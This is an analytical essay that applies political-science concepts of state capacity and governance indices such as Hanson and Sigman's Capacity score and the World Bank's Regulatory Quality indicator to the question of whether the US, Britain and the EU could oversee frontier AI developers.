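# State capacity frameworks from political science applied to the regulation of frontier AI

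## What state capacity means, and what overseeing frontier AI requires of a state

State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. Political scientists use the idea to explain why one government collects the taxes it levies and enforces the laws it passes while another with similar laws does neither. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, most of which are built by a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An analyst who has to judge whether a state could oversee these developers, and defend that judgment, needs more than a general impression that the country is rich and well run. A well-run pension system, for example, is weak evidence that officials can tell whether a new model would help someone make a nerve agent. Political scientists have already developed terms for the abilities involved and some ways to measure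 them, and have long experience of how those measurements go wrong.

Three public bodies matter most here. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security. Older documents use its earlier names, first the AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests advanced models and researches their risks. When the British government scrapped its technology ministry in July 2026, it moved AI policy and dealings with the institute to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The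 EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models. It is the only one of the three backed by a statute that binds developers.

### Where the idea comes from

Discussions of state capacity usually start with Max Weber's 1919 definition of the state as the organisation that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within its territory. Weber also stressed that a modern state needs a professional bureaucracy to manage complicated business. Theda Skocpol, whose work in the 1980s helped revive interest in the state as an actor, named the general underpinnings of state capacity as control of territory, plentiful resources, and loyal and skilled officials. She wrote of state *capacities*, in the plural, because a state can be strong in one field of policy and weak in another. Charles Tilly (1990) argued that European rulers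 had to raise revenue and build armies to survive against their neighbours, and that the institutions they built for war proved useful for many other purposes.

Most later writers build on Michael Mann's 1984 distinction between infrastructural and despotic power. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and "implement logistically political decisions throughout the realm". A government uses it when it has employers withhold income tax from wages. Despotic power is the range of things rulers may do without routine negotiation with groups in society, such as closing a newspaper by presidential decree without having to ask a court or parliament. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, repeat an illustration from *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the Red Queen's despotic power is her ability to order a head cut off and her infrastructural power is her ability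 to hunt Alice down.

A state can use despotic power to order a halt to the training of an AI model, but it needs infrastructural power to find the data centre and to know a week later whether the training has stopped. Infrastructural power often works through private parties, as when employers withhold income tax. The voluntary access that developers give to AISI is only partly similar, because developers can withdraw it, whereas employers cannot choose to stop withholding tax.

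Scholars still disagree on a precise definition of state capacity. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), find agreement that it concerns the ability to implement goals or policies, and then tie it to the core functions of any modern state: defence, internal order, basic infrastructure and revenue. Lindvall and Teorell define it as the strength of the causal relationship between a policy and its intended outcome, or how much adopting the policy raises the chance of that outcome. This depends on the resources the state can use, chiefly revenue, skilled staff and information. Nobody can measure capacity directly, because nobody observes what would have happened without the policy. Analysts can observe the resources, which are an imperfect guide because a government may use them poorly. But governments have so far given frontier developers few binding orders, so there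 is little other evidence of their capacity to regulate frontier AI.

### What capacity is not

The most common mistake is to read a lack of will as a lack of capacity. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the Trump administration settled the details of tests to measure the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models in August 2026, and made them voluntary. That design shows what the administration was willing to ask for, but it is hardly evidence of whether federal officials could run compulsory tests. Hanson and Sigman give this problem as a reason to look at what exists inside the state's organisations instead of at the state's effects on society, because an analyst who looks only at effects cannot tell a decision not to use power from an inability to use it.

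It can be hard to tell whether a state is unable to act or has chosen not to. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, CAISSI has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research; in August Congress began asking what had happened to its reports on the safety of particular systems. The departures suggest that the center can no longer do everything it did, but it can still release documents, since NIST was inviting comments in December on a draft CAISSI guide to measuring how much AI helps a user do something. The same story, citing two former officials, describes a recent request that staff report informally to a White House office, which raises the possibility that someone does not want the results made public. The public facts do not show which explanation is correct, so scoring the missing reports as low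 capacity would be a guess.

Will and capacity affect each other over time. Lindvall and Teorell, following the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson, describe a government as constantly choosing whether to spend its resources on current aims or invest them in the means to pursue later ones. A government that does not want to regulate AI has little reason to train inspectors, so its successor will have none, even if it wants to regulate.

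Francis Fukuyama (2004) addresses a different confusion by distinguishing a state's scope, the range of activities it takes on, from its strength, how well it carries them out. His example was the United States, where the state does comparatively little but is strong at making and enforcing law within those limits. A legislature can widen a state's scope quickly by passing an AI act, but strength comes more slowly because the state has to accumulate skilled officials. Britain is nearly the reverse case, with considerable strength inside a narrow scope. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called AISI an internationally recognised centre of expertise in testing, but noted that it "is not a regulator".

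The third distinction is between state capacity and regime type. A regime is the set of rules, written or unwritten, that determines who holds power. Autocrats tend to have more despotic power because fewer people can refuse them, but they would not necessarily control AI developers better, since that also depends on what the government wants. Lindvall and Teorell separate the state's influence over society, which is capacity, from society's control over the government's aims. Democracy is largely a matter of the second. Corporate lobbying also belongs there, since a developer with friends in the cabinet may ensure that the government never issues an order, even though the state could enforce one.

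### Four dimensions

Scholars divide state capacity into different dimensions. A 2013 review by Luciana Cingolani, cited by Hanson and Sigman, found at least seven in use. Hanson and Sigman use three (extractive, coercive and administrative), which are strongly interrelated in data across countries. Lindvall and Teorell object to including coercion because they see it as an instrument that resources make effective. A framework for frontier AI can also give armies and police a small place because nobody expects a developer to resist with weapons. It is less certain whether the state has the authority, people and knowledge to enforce an order, and four dimensions cover those needs.

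Fiscal capacity is the ability to raise revenue and, in this report, to direct it to oversight. The classic measure is tax revenue as a share of GDP. Scholars often use this measure as a proxy for state capacity as a whole, because a government that taxes well must be able to reach people, keep records, trust its own collectors and punish evasion.

Legal capacity is the ability to make binding rules and have them obeyed. Economists usually use the term more narrowly, to mean the enforcement of contracts and property rights. They measure it with expert ratings of how secure property is, or with the time a court takes to enforce a simple commercial contract. A country can score very well on both measures and still have no law that lets an official ask to see an AI model.

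Administrative capacity covers the skill, organisation and procedures of the officials who carry out policy. Researchers in Weber's tradition look at whether officials get their posts by examination and qualification or through a patron, and whether they can expect a predictable career. These indicators are good for detecting corruption and amateurism, but they were not designed to measure whether officials understand machine learning.

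Informational capacity is the ability to collect, check and use information about what the state governs. Its classic indicator is whether the state holds a census, and how regularly. Other indicators are population registers, a statistical yearbook, and an agency that processes the figures. All of them concern people and territory, which stay in place and change slowly.

### The five tasks of oversight

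Oversight consists of five tasks. With a new model, officials must learn what the developer is building, judge how dangerous it is, decide what to do about it, compel the developer to act, and then check that it did. Funding is not listed separately because all five tasks need it. The list can be roughly tested against the ten gaps that the Commons committee found in Britain's arrangements, most of which fit easily under one of the tasks.

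Learning requires informational capacity, and also legal capacity when a developer would rather withhold something. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, so it depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) describe this arrangement as under threat in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The committee's list includes the lack of a power of access, no compulsory incident reporting, and weak protection for whistleblowers, each of which would close off a different way for officials to learn about problems.

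Judging a risk mainly tests a state's administrative capacity, because officials need expertise above all. They can outsource part of the work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with CAISSI. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied the skill in building tests. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, and Scale kept them out of circulation so that no model could have learned them beforehand. Across roughly 30 frontier models, accuracy was generally about 50%, and about 67% for the best. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Somebody still has to decide whether a model that scores 67% is safe to release, and Scale's own head of policy said that the analysis and the policy decisions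 after it had to be the government's.

To make decisions about frontier AI, a state needs a standard to decide by and someone with the authority to apply it. This requires both administrative and legal capacity, and it is also where political will can most affect the outcome. The first gap the committee identified is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk it would accept. Without that definition, two competent officials can read the same test results and reach opposite conclusions, with no procedure for resolving the disagreement. The committee also insisted that these choices belong to ministers answerable to Parliament. AISI can inform the choices, but even a very good testing body cannot provide the mandate to make them.

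Compelling is the task for legal capacity proper. Lindvall and Teorell put the logic of a penalty in one line. If *y* is doing what the state wants and *~y* is refusing, a threat works when

u(y) > u(~y) − u(punishment),

that is, when complying leaves the company better off than refusing and paying for it. For a frontier developer the value of refusing may be very large, since a few months' delay can cost it a lead over its rivals, and the punishment has to be large to match. States have gentler instruments as well. They can reward compliance or argue for it, and the American and British testing arrangements rest largely on persuasion and mutual advantage. These work while the developer's interests and the government's lie close together. The committee found that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, and noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of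 the leading models, which puts them beyond its jurisdiction in any case.

Checking compliance depends on informational capacity, which in turn depends on administrative capacity. The inequality above assumes that the state can tell who complied. If it catches a refusal only with probability *q*, the expected punishment is *q* times its full size, and the threat disappears as *q* falls towards zero, whatever the fine. A tax office keeps *q* high with reports from employers and banks, which have little reason to lie for the taxpayer. No comparable third party reports on what happens inside an AI company. None of the committee's ten gaps directly concerns confirming that a developer obeyed an order; the closest is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) calls AI verification, which tests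 developers' claims about how they built and assessed their systems, an "emerging field" and says that details of government support will follow. In the United States, President Trump asked the leading companies in September 2026 to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor whether they did.

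## Deciding what to assess: the whole state or the bodies that oversee AI

An analyst who wants to know whether a state can oversee frontier AI must first decide whether to give the whole state a single score, judge each dimension of capacity separately, or assess only the bodies that would deal with a developer. The choice greatly affects the answer. *The State Capacity Dataset*, which Hanson and Sigman published alongside their article, puts the United States and Britain in 14th and 15th place for 2010 and China far below them, beside Mexico. This ranking is poor evidence that Washington and London are about equally able to oversee AI developers and that Beijing is much less able, though that might be true.

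### One score for a whole state

Hanson and Sigman aimed to produce a comparable measure of state capacity for every state in every year from 1960 to 2015, covering 177 states and 8,254 country-years. They began with three dimensions (extractive, coercive and administrative) that they thought were the minimum a modern state needs and seemed the most likely to be distinct from one another. They then gathered 21 indicators, some of them counts, such as soldiers per thousand people, and others experts' ratings. They mixed the two deliberately, because a tax figure partly reflects political choices and an expert who knows that a country is growing fast may overrate its civil service. They left out social outcomes such as infant mortality and school enrolment.

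The table groups the indicators by the dimension they mainly belong to and gives each one's correlation with the final score.

| Dimension | Indicators and their correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Extractive | Expert rating of fiscal capacity (0.73); efficiency of revenue collection (0.67); tax revenue as a share of GDP (0.66); share of taxes from income (0.57); share of taxes from foreign trade (−0.67) |
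| Coercive | Law and order (0.77); monopoly on the use of force (0.74); military spending per head (0.70); authority over territory (0.66); age of the state (0.42); military personnel (0.26); police officers (0.03) |
| Administrative | Statistical capacity (0.83); bureaucratic quality (0.81); impartial administration (0.80); quality of public administration (0.74); budget management (0.71); administrative efficiency (0.70); information capacity (0.66); merit-based careers in economic agencies (0.59); census frequency (0.59) |

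Trade taxes have a negative sign because customs duties are easy to collect, so a state that relies on them probably cannot administer an income tax.

Because nobody can observe capacity directly, Hanson and Sigman treat it as a latent variable, a quantity that they infer from the pattern among things they can observe. Their measurement equation is

x_kit = c_k + Σ_j λ_kj y_jit + ε_ki

Here x_kit is the recorded value of indicator *k*, such as tax revenue as a share of GDP, for country *i* in year *t*. The latent quantity y_jit is the country's level on dimension *j* that year, and the sum runs over the model's *J* dimensions. The loading λ_kj is how much indicator *k* changes when dimension *j* rises by one unit, and it is the same for every country and year. The intercept c_k is the indicator's expected value for a country at zero on every dimension. The error ε_ki is the part of the indicator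 that capacity does not explain.

Every term on the right-hand side of the equation is unknown. Hanson and Sigman estimated them by Bayesian simulation. A computer runs several separate chains of guesses, each visiting possible answers in proportion to how probable the data make them. If the chains converge on the same distribution, the data are enough to determine an answer. Hanson and Sigman ran the model with one, two and three dimensions. The chains converged consistently with one dimension but typically did not with two or three.

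A second test gave a similar result. Hanson and Sigman took the data for 1995 to 2015, filled the gaps with statistical estimates, and ran a factor analysis with three factors that were allowed to correlate. The first factor mixed administrative and tax indicators, the second combined the monopoly of force, control of territory, and law and order, and the third consisted mainly of military spending and personnel. None of the three matched a single dimension from the theory. They therefore report one number, called Capacity, which ranges from −2.31 to 2.96.

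The Capacity score also predicts outcomes outside the data used to build it. Other researchers had posted ten letters to undeliverable addresses in each of 159 countries to see how many would come back. With income per head held constant, a country scoring one point higher on Capacity returned about 21 percentage points more of its letters and took 69 fewer days to do so. The score therefore reflects something about administration beyond wealth, although its correlation with the logarithm of GDP per head is 0.79. But returning letters is a routine task that postal services repeat constantly, unlike assessing a new AI model.

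### Why the dimensions may still come apart

The failure of the larger models supports only the claim that nobody can recover separate extractive, coercive and administrative scores from these 21 indicators in this sample. It doesn't prove that state capacity is one thing, so that a state strong in tax collection is strong in everything. Hanson and Sigman accept that states differ in which capabilities they have developed most. They conclude that significant strength in one dimension probably requires at least some strength in the others, which still allows a state to be much stronger in one dimension than in another.

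The sample matters a great deal here. It runs from Somalia to Denmark, and across that range almost every institution improves together. The states that might plausibly oversee frontier developers mostly sit in a small part of it. Suppose that two dimensions correlate at 0.8 across all states, and that an analyst keeps only a group of rich ones whose spread on the first dimension is a quarter of the spread in the full sample. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation inside the group is

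(0.8 × 0.25) / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.25²) ≈ 0.32.

The first dimension accounts for 64% of the variation in the second across the full sample, but only about 10% among the rich states. Although the link between the dimensions is the same in both groups, knowing that a rich state taxes well is little help in predicting how well it does anything else.

The dataset ends in 2015, eight years before Britain founded AISI, and none of its indicators concerns the regulation of technology. It also covers only states, and the European Union is not one, so the EU's AI Office has no score.

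### Capacity as a product of resources

Hanson and Sigman's equation treats the indicators as effects of capacity, so the absence of one matters little if the rest are present. Lindvall and Teorell instead treat revenue, skilled staff and information as resources that produce capacity. They would multiply the three, as economists do when they relate a firm's output to its labour and capital, to reflect the idea that a state cannot make up for the lack of one resource by having more of another.

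Averaging the scores and multiplying them can produce opposite rankings. For example, one oversight body might score 0.9 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information, on a scale from 0 to 1, while another scores 0.6 for all three. The first body ranks higher on a simple average, by 0.63 to 0.60, but lower on the product, by 0.081 to 0.216. The product seems to better describe what the first body could achieve, because its well-paid experts would have almost no access to developers.

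Lindvall and Teorell also give a reason to doubt that one score can serve every purpose. Different ways of getting people to comply draw on different resources, which are only partly interchangeable. Punishment depends on catching those who refuse. To reward people, a state needs money and detailed knowledge of their economic circumstances, but it need not watch every case once the incentives are right. Persuasion doesn't require knowing who complied. A government could therefore be very good at attracting data centres with subsidies but have no way to find out that a developer had withheld a bad test result.

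Lindvall and Teorell object to counting coercion as a dimension of state capacity, and also to the whole division into extractive, coercive and administrative capacity. They call the division a category mistake because it puts an instrument (coercion) beside a resource (administration) and a way of getting more resources (extraction). The objection has some force, but it does not bring the analysis to the level of individual agencies. Lindvall and Teorell knowingly simplify by treating the bureaucracy as a government resource, and they leave relations between ministers and officials for later work.

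### Differences between agencies

Brazil has long been the standard case for studying those differences, because scholars noticed "islands of excellence" in a state otherwise full of patronage. *State Capacity, Bureaucratic Politicization, and Corruption in the Brazilian State* (Bersch, Praca and Taylor, 2017) used records on more than 326,000 civil servants to map the federal agencies. According to Taylor's presentation *State Capacity, Politicization, and Why it Matters in Brazil*, the team matched personnel records from the 95 most significant agencies with electoral court data on party membership.

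The team used four indicators of an agency's capacity: the proportion of staff in core or expert careers, their average length of service, the use of staff requisitioned from other agencies, and the average salary. Its three indicators of autonomy were the proportions of party members among senior appointees, junior appointees and regular civil servants. It separately recorded how many employees belonged to the dominant party. It then estimated latent scores with a model from the same family as Hanson and Sigman's, applied to agencies instead of countries.

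Capacity and autonomy emerged as distinct dimensions, and the correlations among capacity, autonomy and partisan dominance were low. Bersch and colleagues counted stories about corruption in each agency in the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* over the decade from 2002, and found more about agencies with low capacity, low autonomy or a staff dominated by one party. Press coverage is a rough measure of corruption, since reporters may cover agencies with large budgets more closely, and the associations do not establish causation.

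The two studies separate capacity into different parts, so this result does not contradict the worldwide finding. The Brazilian work shows that an analyst can measure agencies individually, from objective records and fairly cheaply, and that doing so reveals differences that do not appear in a national score.

The Brazilian scores cannot show how large the gaps between agencies are, because the model fixes their mean at zero and their variance at one. They rank agencies in units that have no meaning outside Brazil. *Governance Indicators and the Level of Analysis Problem* (Gingerich 2013) has more direct evidence from South America, where the differences between agencies within a country were often much larger than the differences between countries. Researchers who use a country's average capacity to explain a specific outcome are then measuring mostly the wrong agencies. The gaps may not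 be as wide in richer states with less patronage, but the ministries that oversee AI in those states also do a lot of unrelated work. The US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, also runs the census and the weather service, so even a score for the department would mostly reflect work other than AI oversight.

The statistical method will not transfer, because a latent-variable model needs dozens of agencies and there are three main AI oversight bodies. Some of the indicators would also mislead, such as length of service at AISI, where nobody can have worked for much more than three years. The practice of looking inside each body is still useful. Stanford CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary of later research that drew on surveys of Brazilian officials, similarly advises understanding what an agency can do before deciding how much freedom it should have.

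Hanson and Sigman raise a serious objection to assessing individual agencies. An agency may be weak only because the government never cared to build it up, and a low score would then reflect a lack of will rather than a lack of capacity. They are right about what the score means, but how much this matters depends on the question. If a dangerous model is due for release next month, a neglected agency is as little use as one the state was unable to build. A forecast of what a newly determined government could do in five years, however, must separate will from capacity, and the general strength of the state becomes relevant again.

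### Capacity to do what?

Asking what a state capacity framework is for matters most when someone has already applied it to AI, because the result looks ready to use. In *Generative AI‐Making and State‐Making*, Wang (2025) draws on Charles Tilly's account of how war built European states to argue that rivalry over AI now has a similar effect. In Wang's account, leaders invest more in the state when they perceive stronger competition. Their goal is "sovereign AI", the ability to develop AI with domestic infrastructure, data, workers and companies.

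Wang names four capacities. Extractive capacity is the ability to mobilise capital, data and other materials for a domestic AI industry. Coercive capacity is the authority to use non-market means to direct industry and society. Delivery capacity is the ability to coordinate those involved and to provide public goods such as research networks and education. Informational capacity is the ability to gather and analyse what policymakers need to know about the technology, its social effects and the global competition. Wang rated four countries by reading leaders' statements and official documents from 2017 onwards, then looking at national strategies and at the institutions and programmes that governments had set up.

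| Capacity | United States | France | Brazil | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Extractive | Very strong | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Delivery | Very strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Informational | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The selection of cases weakens the study as a test of the theory. Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacities, in order to look for a common cause. Without a country that perceived little rivalry, whether it built much capacity or none, the study cannot show that perceived rivalry was responsible. The ratings are also imprecise. Wang describes coercive measures in Singapore as less pronounced but gives them the same rating as France's, and rating all four countries "strong" on information does not help to compare them.

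For oversight, the larger problem is Wang's criteria for a high rating. Wang rates the United States "very strong" on coercion mainly because it restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models to hold back China. Those controls limit what companies may sell abroad, but they give no official the right to inspect a model at home, where federal testing is still voluntary. Wang marks France down for being largely regulatory instead of overtly competitive, and rates Brazil's coercive capacity as limited partly because it concentrates on overseeing how people use AI. An analyst interested in restraint would want to give credit for both approaches.

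The extractive ratings have the same slant. The American score rests heavily on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre initiative by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. That money goes to building what a regulator would have to oversee, and none of it is public revenue that could pay inspectors. The American information rating draws on advisory bodies that work mainly on national strategy. France's is more relevant to overseeing AI because it includes INESIA, a national institute set up in 2025 to evaluate AI models and their security.

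Wang did not set out to measure oversight, so his rating of US coercive capacity as "very strong" does not show that the United States could make OpenAI stop. The capacity to promote AI and the capacity to oversee it do overlap. A government that trains machine-learning researchers for industrial policy has more people to recruit as evaluators, and one that has learned to trace chips abroad may find it easier to trace them at home. But promoting a company can also reduce the state's leverage over it. When a government makes a company its national champion, as President Macron did in arranging Mistral AI's partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, some of the government's plans come to depend on the company's success, and an order that sets the company back also disrupts those plans.

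### Choosing the unit, and noticing a bad choice

A workable rule is to name one oversight task and assess the smallest group of bodies that could carry it out from beginning to end. The task should be specific enough that one could tell if the bodies failed at it, such as "stop the release of a model that has failed a safety test". In Britain, AISI could supply the test result, but nobody has the power to stop the release, so the group must include the ministers and Parliament, who would need to create that power. In the EU, the group would be the AI Office and whoever in the Commission and the courts must back its decisions. The analyst then assesses that group's financial, legal, administrative and information capacity separately.

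A national score is still useful for comparing many countries over decades, which is what Hanson and Sigman made theirs for. Where a country has no oversight body, the score also gives a rough idea of how hard it would be to build one.

A change in the facts usually reveals a bad choice of what to assess. If an assessment of American oversight would have given the same result before CAISI lost staff, its unit is too large. If a country's score rises when the government helps a developer build faster, the analyst has measured promotion of AI rather than oversight. A unit can also be too small. AISI would do well on almost any test of technical skill, but an analyst who looked only at AISI could not say what would happen if a developer refused to hand over a model.

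## What published governance indices can and cannot show

An analyst who has chosen an oversight task and the bodies responsible for it will usually find existing governance scores for the country. One of the most tempting is the World Bank's Regulatory Quality score, because its name seems to describe what the analyst wants to know. It is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators, which the Bank has published since 1999. The other five are Voice and Accountability, Political Stability, Government Effectiveness, Rule of Law and Control of Corruption. The indicators cover more than 200 economies and now run through 2025, according to the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026).

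Regulatory Quality has a narrower meaning than its name suggests. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines it as perceptions of a government's ability to design and implement policies and regulations that "promote private sector development". This definition ties capacity to one purpose. An official who skilfully enforces a rule that slows an industry down shows capacity, but not the kind this indicator is meant to capture.

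### What earns a high score

The World Bank compiles the indicators entirely from 35 existing sources, of which 14 are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. Sixteen of them contribute to Regulatory Quality, and the Bank treats seven of these as globally representative. The seven include risk ratings that the Economist Intelligence Unit, the PRS Group and S&P Global sell to investors. They also include the World Economic Forum's survey of executives, the Bank's own survey of firms, the World Justice Project's index of the rule of law, and ratings by the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank that favours limited government. The table lists the questions from these seven sources, as given in the World Bank's *Regulatory Quality (RQ)* (2025).

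| Provider | What the provider asks about or rates |
|---|---|
| Economist Intelligence Unit | Discriminatory tariffs; discriminatory taxes; red tape; excessive protection; price controls; intellectual property; unfair competitive practices |
| World Economic Forum | Burden of regulation; ease of compliance; efficiency of the law in challenging regulations and in settling disputes; intellectual property; non-tariff barriers; property rights |
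| Heritage Foundation | Financial freedom; investment freedom |
| PRS Group | Payment delays; freedom to take profits out of the country |
| World Bank Enterprise Surveys | Managers' dealings with regulations and the time these take; tax administration, customs and labour rules as obstacles |
| World Justice Project | Regulatory enforcement |
| S&P Global | Policy instability; regulatory burden; tax inconsistency |

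Most of the other nine sources cover particular regions or poorer countries. The exception is a survey of 72 economies by the Swiss business school IMD. It asks executives whether bureaucracy and labour regulations hinder business, and whether foreign investors are free to acquire control of domestic companies. A government may therefore score lower because it can block a foreign takeover of an AI developer, even though an overseer would want that power.

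Suppose a government required every frontier developer to submit its models to a public inspector before release. This would probably lower the country's Regulatory Quality score, if it changed the score at all, because executives would report a heavier burden and more time spent on compliance. The change would be too small to notice, since very few of the firms surveyed build AI models. Effective regulation does raise a country's marks on some items. The World Justice Project rates whether governments enforce their regulations, and IMD asks whether competition law prevents unfair competition. But a country can get a high overall score with only middling marks on these items.

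### From answers to a score

The Bank first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. For example, a 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.33. The Bank then averages each provider's answers within a dimension, so a provider with twenty questions counts no more than a provider with two. When a provider publishes only every few years, the Bank repeats the provider's last figure in the years between.

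The averages are still not comparable, because one provider may rate nearly every country between 6 and 10 out of 10 while another uses the whole range. The Bank deals with this by using an unobserved components model. It belongs to the same broad family as the model behind Hanson and Sigman's Capacity score, and treats each provider's figure as a noisy signal of the country's true level:

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) [g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t)]

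Here y is provider *k*'s figure for country *c* in year *t*, and g is the country's true level of regulatory quality. The terms α and β describe how the provider uses its scale. α is the figure it would give a country with g = 0, and β is how much the figure rises when g rises by one unit. The error ε covers both the provider's mistakes and any mismatch between its questions and the concept of regulatory quality. Its variance, σ²(k), is large for an imprecise provider.

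Jiang and colleagues estimate these terms for the representative providers by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed figures most probable. For the others, they run a regression of each provider's figures on the estimates of g that they have already obtained. They can then work backwards from the figures to the country. They subtract α from each figure, divide by β to put all providers on one scale, and take a weighted average with weights

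w(k) = σ⁻²(k) / (1 + Σ σ⁻²(k′)),

where the sum runs over all the providers that cover the country. A more precise provider gets a larger weight. The 1 in the denominator reflects the assumption, before anyone looks at the data, that a country is probably somewhere near the world average. It pulls each estimate towards that average, and the pull is strongest where there are few providers. The resulting estimates mostly lie between −2.5 and 2.5.

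The same model gives each estimate a standard error:

SD = (1 + Σ σ⁻²(k))^(−1/2).

Multiplying the standard error by 1.64 gives the margin of a 90% interval on either side of the score. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* has a rule of thumb that a score from a single source has about twice the margin of a score from five. If all providers were equally precise, this would require σ⁻² to be 3, because √(1 + 5 × 3) is twice √(1 + 3). About eight of the sixteen sources could plausibly cover a country like the United States. With σ⁻² at 3, its standard error would be 1/√(1 + 8 × 3) = 0.2, and its margin about 0.33 either way.

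The December 2025 revision changed both the model and the scale. Previously the Bank re-estimated the provider terms α, β and σ² every year and fixed the world average at zero, so a country could improve its score only by gaining on the others. Now the Bank holds those terms constant and lets the world average move. It also added three household surveys, dropped three sources, and allowed one question to count towards two dimensions. It recalculated every score back to 1996, so a country's 2023 score may differ between an old download and a new one. For Regulatory Quality, unlike the other five indicators, most of the difference comes from the new model rather than the new data.

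The new 0–100 scale runs between two imaginary countries, one that gets the lowest possible mark from every representative provider and one that gets the highest:

score = 100 × (g − g_worst) / (g_best − g_worst).

The new scale is easier to read than the old one but also easier to misread, because a Regulatory Quality score of 100 would mean top marks for low burdens, open investment, stable policy and everything else in the table, not that the state could handle any regulatory problem. The world average is in the low to mid 50s and has risen more clearly than that of any other dimension. The top of its 1996 interval is below the bottom of the interval for every year from 2005 to 2024. Businesses and analysts evidently find regulation friendlier than they did in 1996, but the rise doesn't show whether governments have become better at restraining an industry.

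### Comparing six countries

In the last few editions before the revision, Singapore scored a little over 2 on Regulatory Quality. The United States, Britain, Germany and France scored roughly 1.1 to 1.8, and China scored slightly below zero. These approximate figures are enough to illustrate how margins of error affect a comparison, but they are too rough to quote as a country's score. The World Bank's current file gives the 2025 values and their intervals.

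The Bank advises users to treat two scores as indistinguishable if their intervals overlap. With a margin of 0.33 on each side, two countries' scores must differ by about 0.66 to be distinguishable. By that rule, China is clearly distinguishable from the other five countries. The four Western countries are hard to tell apart, and Singapore is distinguishable from the lowest-scoring of them but not reliably from the highest.

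The rule is a little too cautious. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so a gap of about 0.46 is already significant at the 90% level. A ranking of these four Western countries would still mostly reflect measurement error. Jiang and colleagues report that more than 60% of all pairs of countries were statistically different in 2024, but most of those pairs are much further apart than Germany and France.

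The one large and reliable gap, in Regulatory Quality, is also the most misleading for AI oversight. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. So China, which has the lowest Regulatory Quality of the six countries, has a compulsory check that the American government lacks. Chinese officials may use that check mainly to look for politically unwelcome answers rather than dangerous capabilities, but a Regulatory Quality score would not show whether they do. The gap is some evidence of whether businesses expect officials to apply rules predictably, which would matter to a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

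### Criticisms and the Bank's replies

In a 2006 OECD study, Christiane Arndt and Charles Oman argued that the experts behind different ratings tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same reports and one another's work. This criticism challenges the model's central assumption, which Jiang and colleagues still make, that different providers' errors are uncorrelated. The margins depend on that assumption. If the eight providers' errors in the example above had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the true margin would be about 0.65 instead of 0.33. The weights can make this worse, because sources that agree with each other get more weight, whether they agree because they are accurate or because they share a mistake.

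The Bank replies that it excludes expert assessments that explicitly draw on other existing data. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the indicators 35 times, leaving out one source each time, and the new scores had correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with the originals. When all sources were weighted equally, the correlation was at least 0.97. These tests show that no single provider determines the results. They do not address Arndt and Oman's objection, because an error shared by all the experts would remain if any one of them were removed. A 2007 reply by the indicators' founders, Daniel Kaufmann and Aart Kraay, with Massimo Mastruzzi, addresses the objection more directly. They compared expert ratings with surveys of firms and found little sign that the experts agreed with one another much more than with the firms. That makes it unlikely that the experts simply copied one another, although experts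 and executives could still be reacting to the same news.

Another criticism concerns whose perceptions the indicators use. Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank argued in 2007 that businesspeople may dislike regulations that the rest of society wants, and may think well of any government whose economy is growing. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) describes the project's material as "subjective perceptions". The Bank defends using perceptions because people act on how they expect officials to behave, corruption and similar problems leave few records, and surveys can show where practice differs from the law. It accepts that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence the answers.

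Survey-based governance indices can show how well a state handles customs or business licensing, because thousands of firms deal with these every year. But governments have given frontier AI developers so few binding orders that almost none of the people surveyed can have any experience of how well a state supervises one. Their answers would have to be guesses based on how the state treats other businesses.

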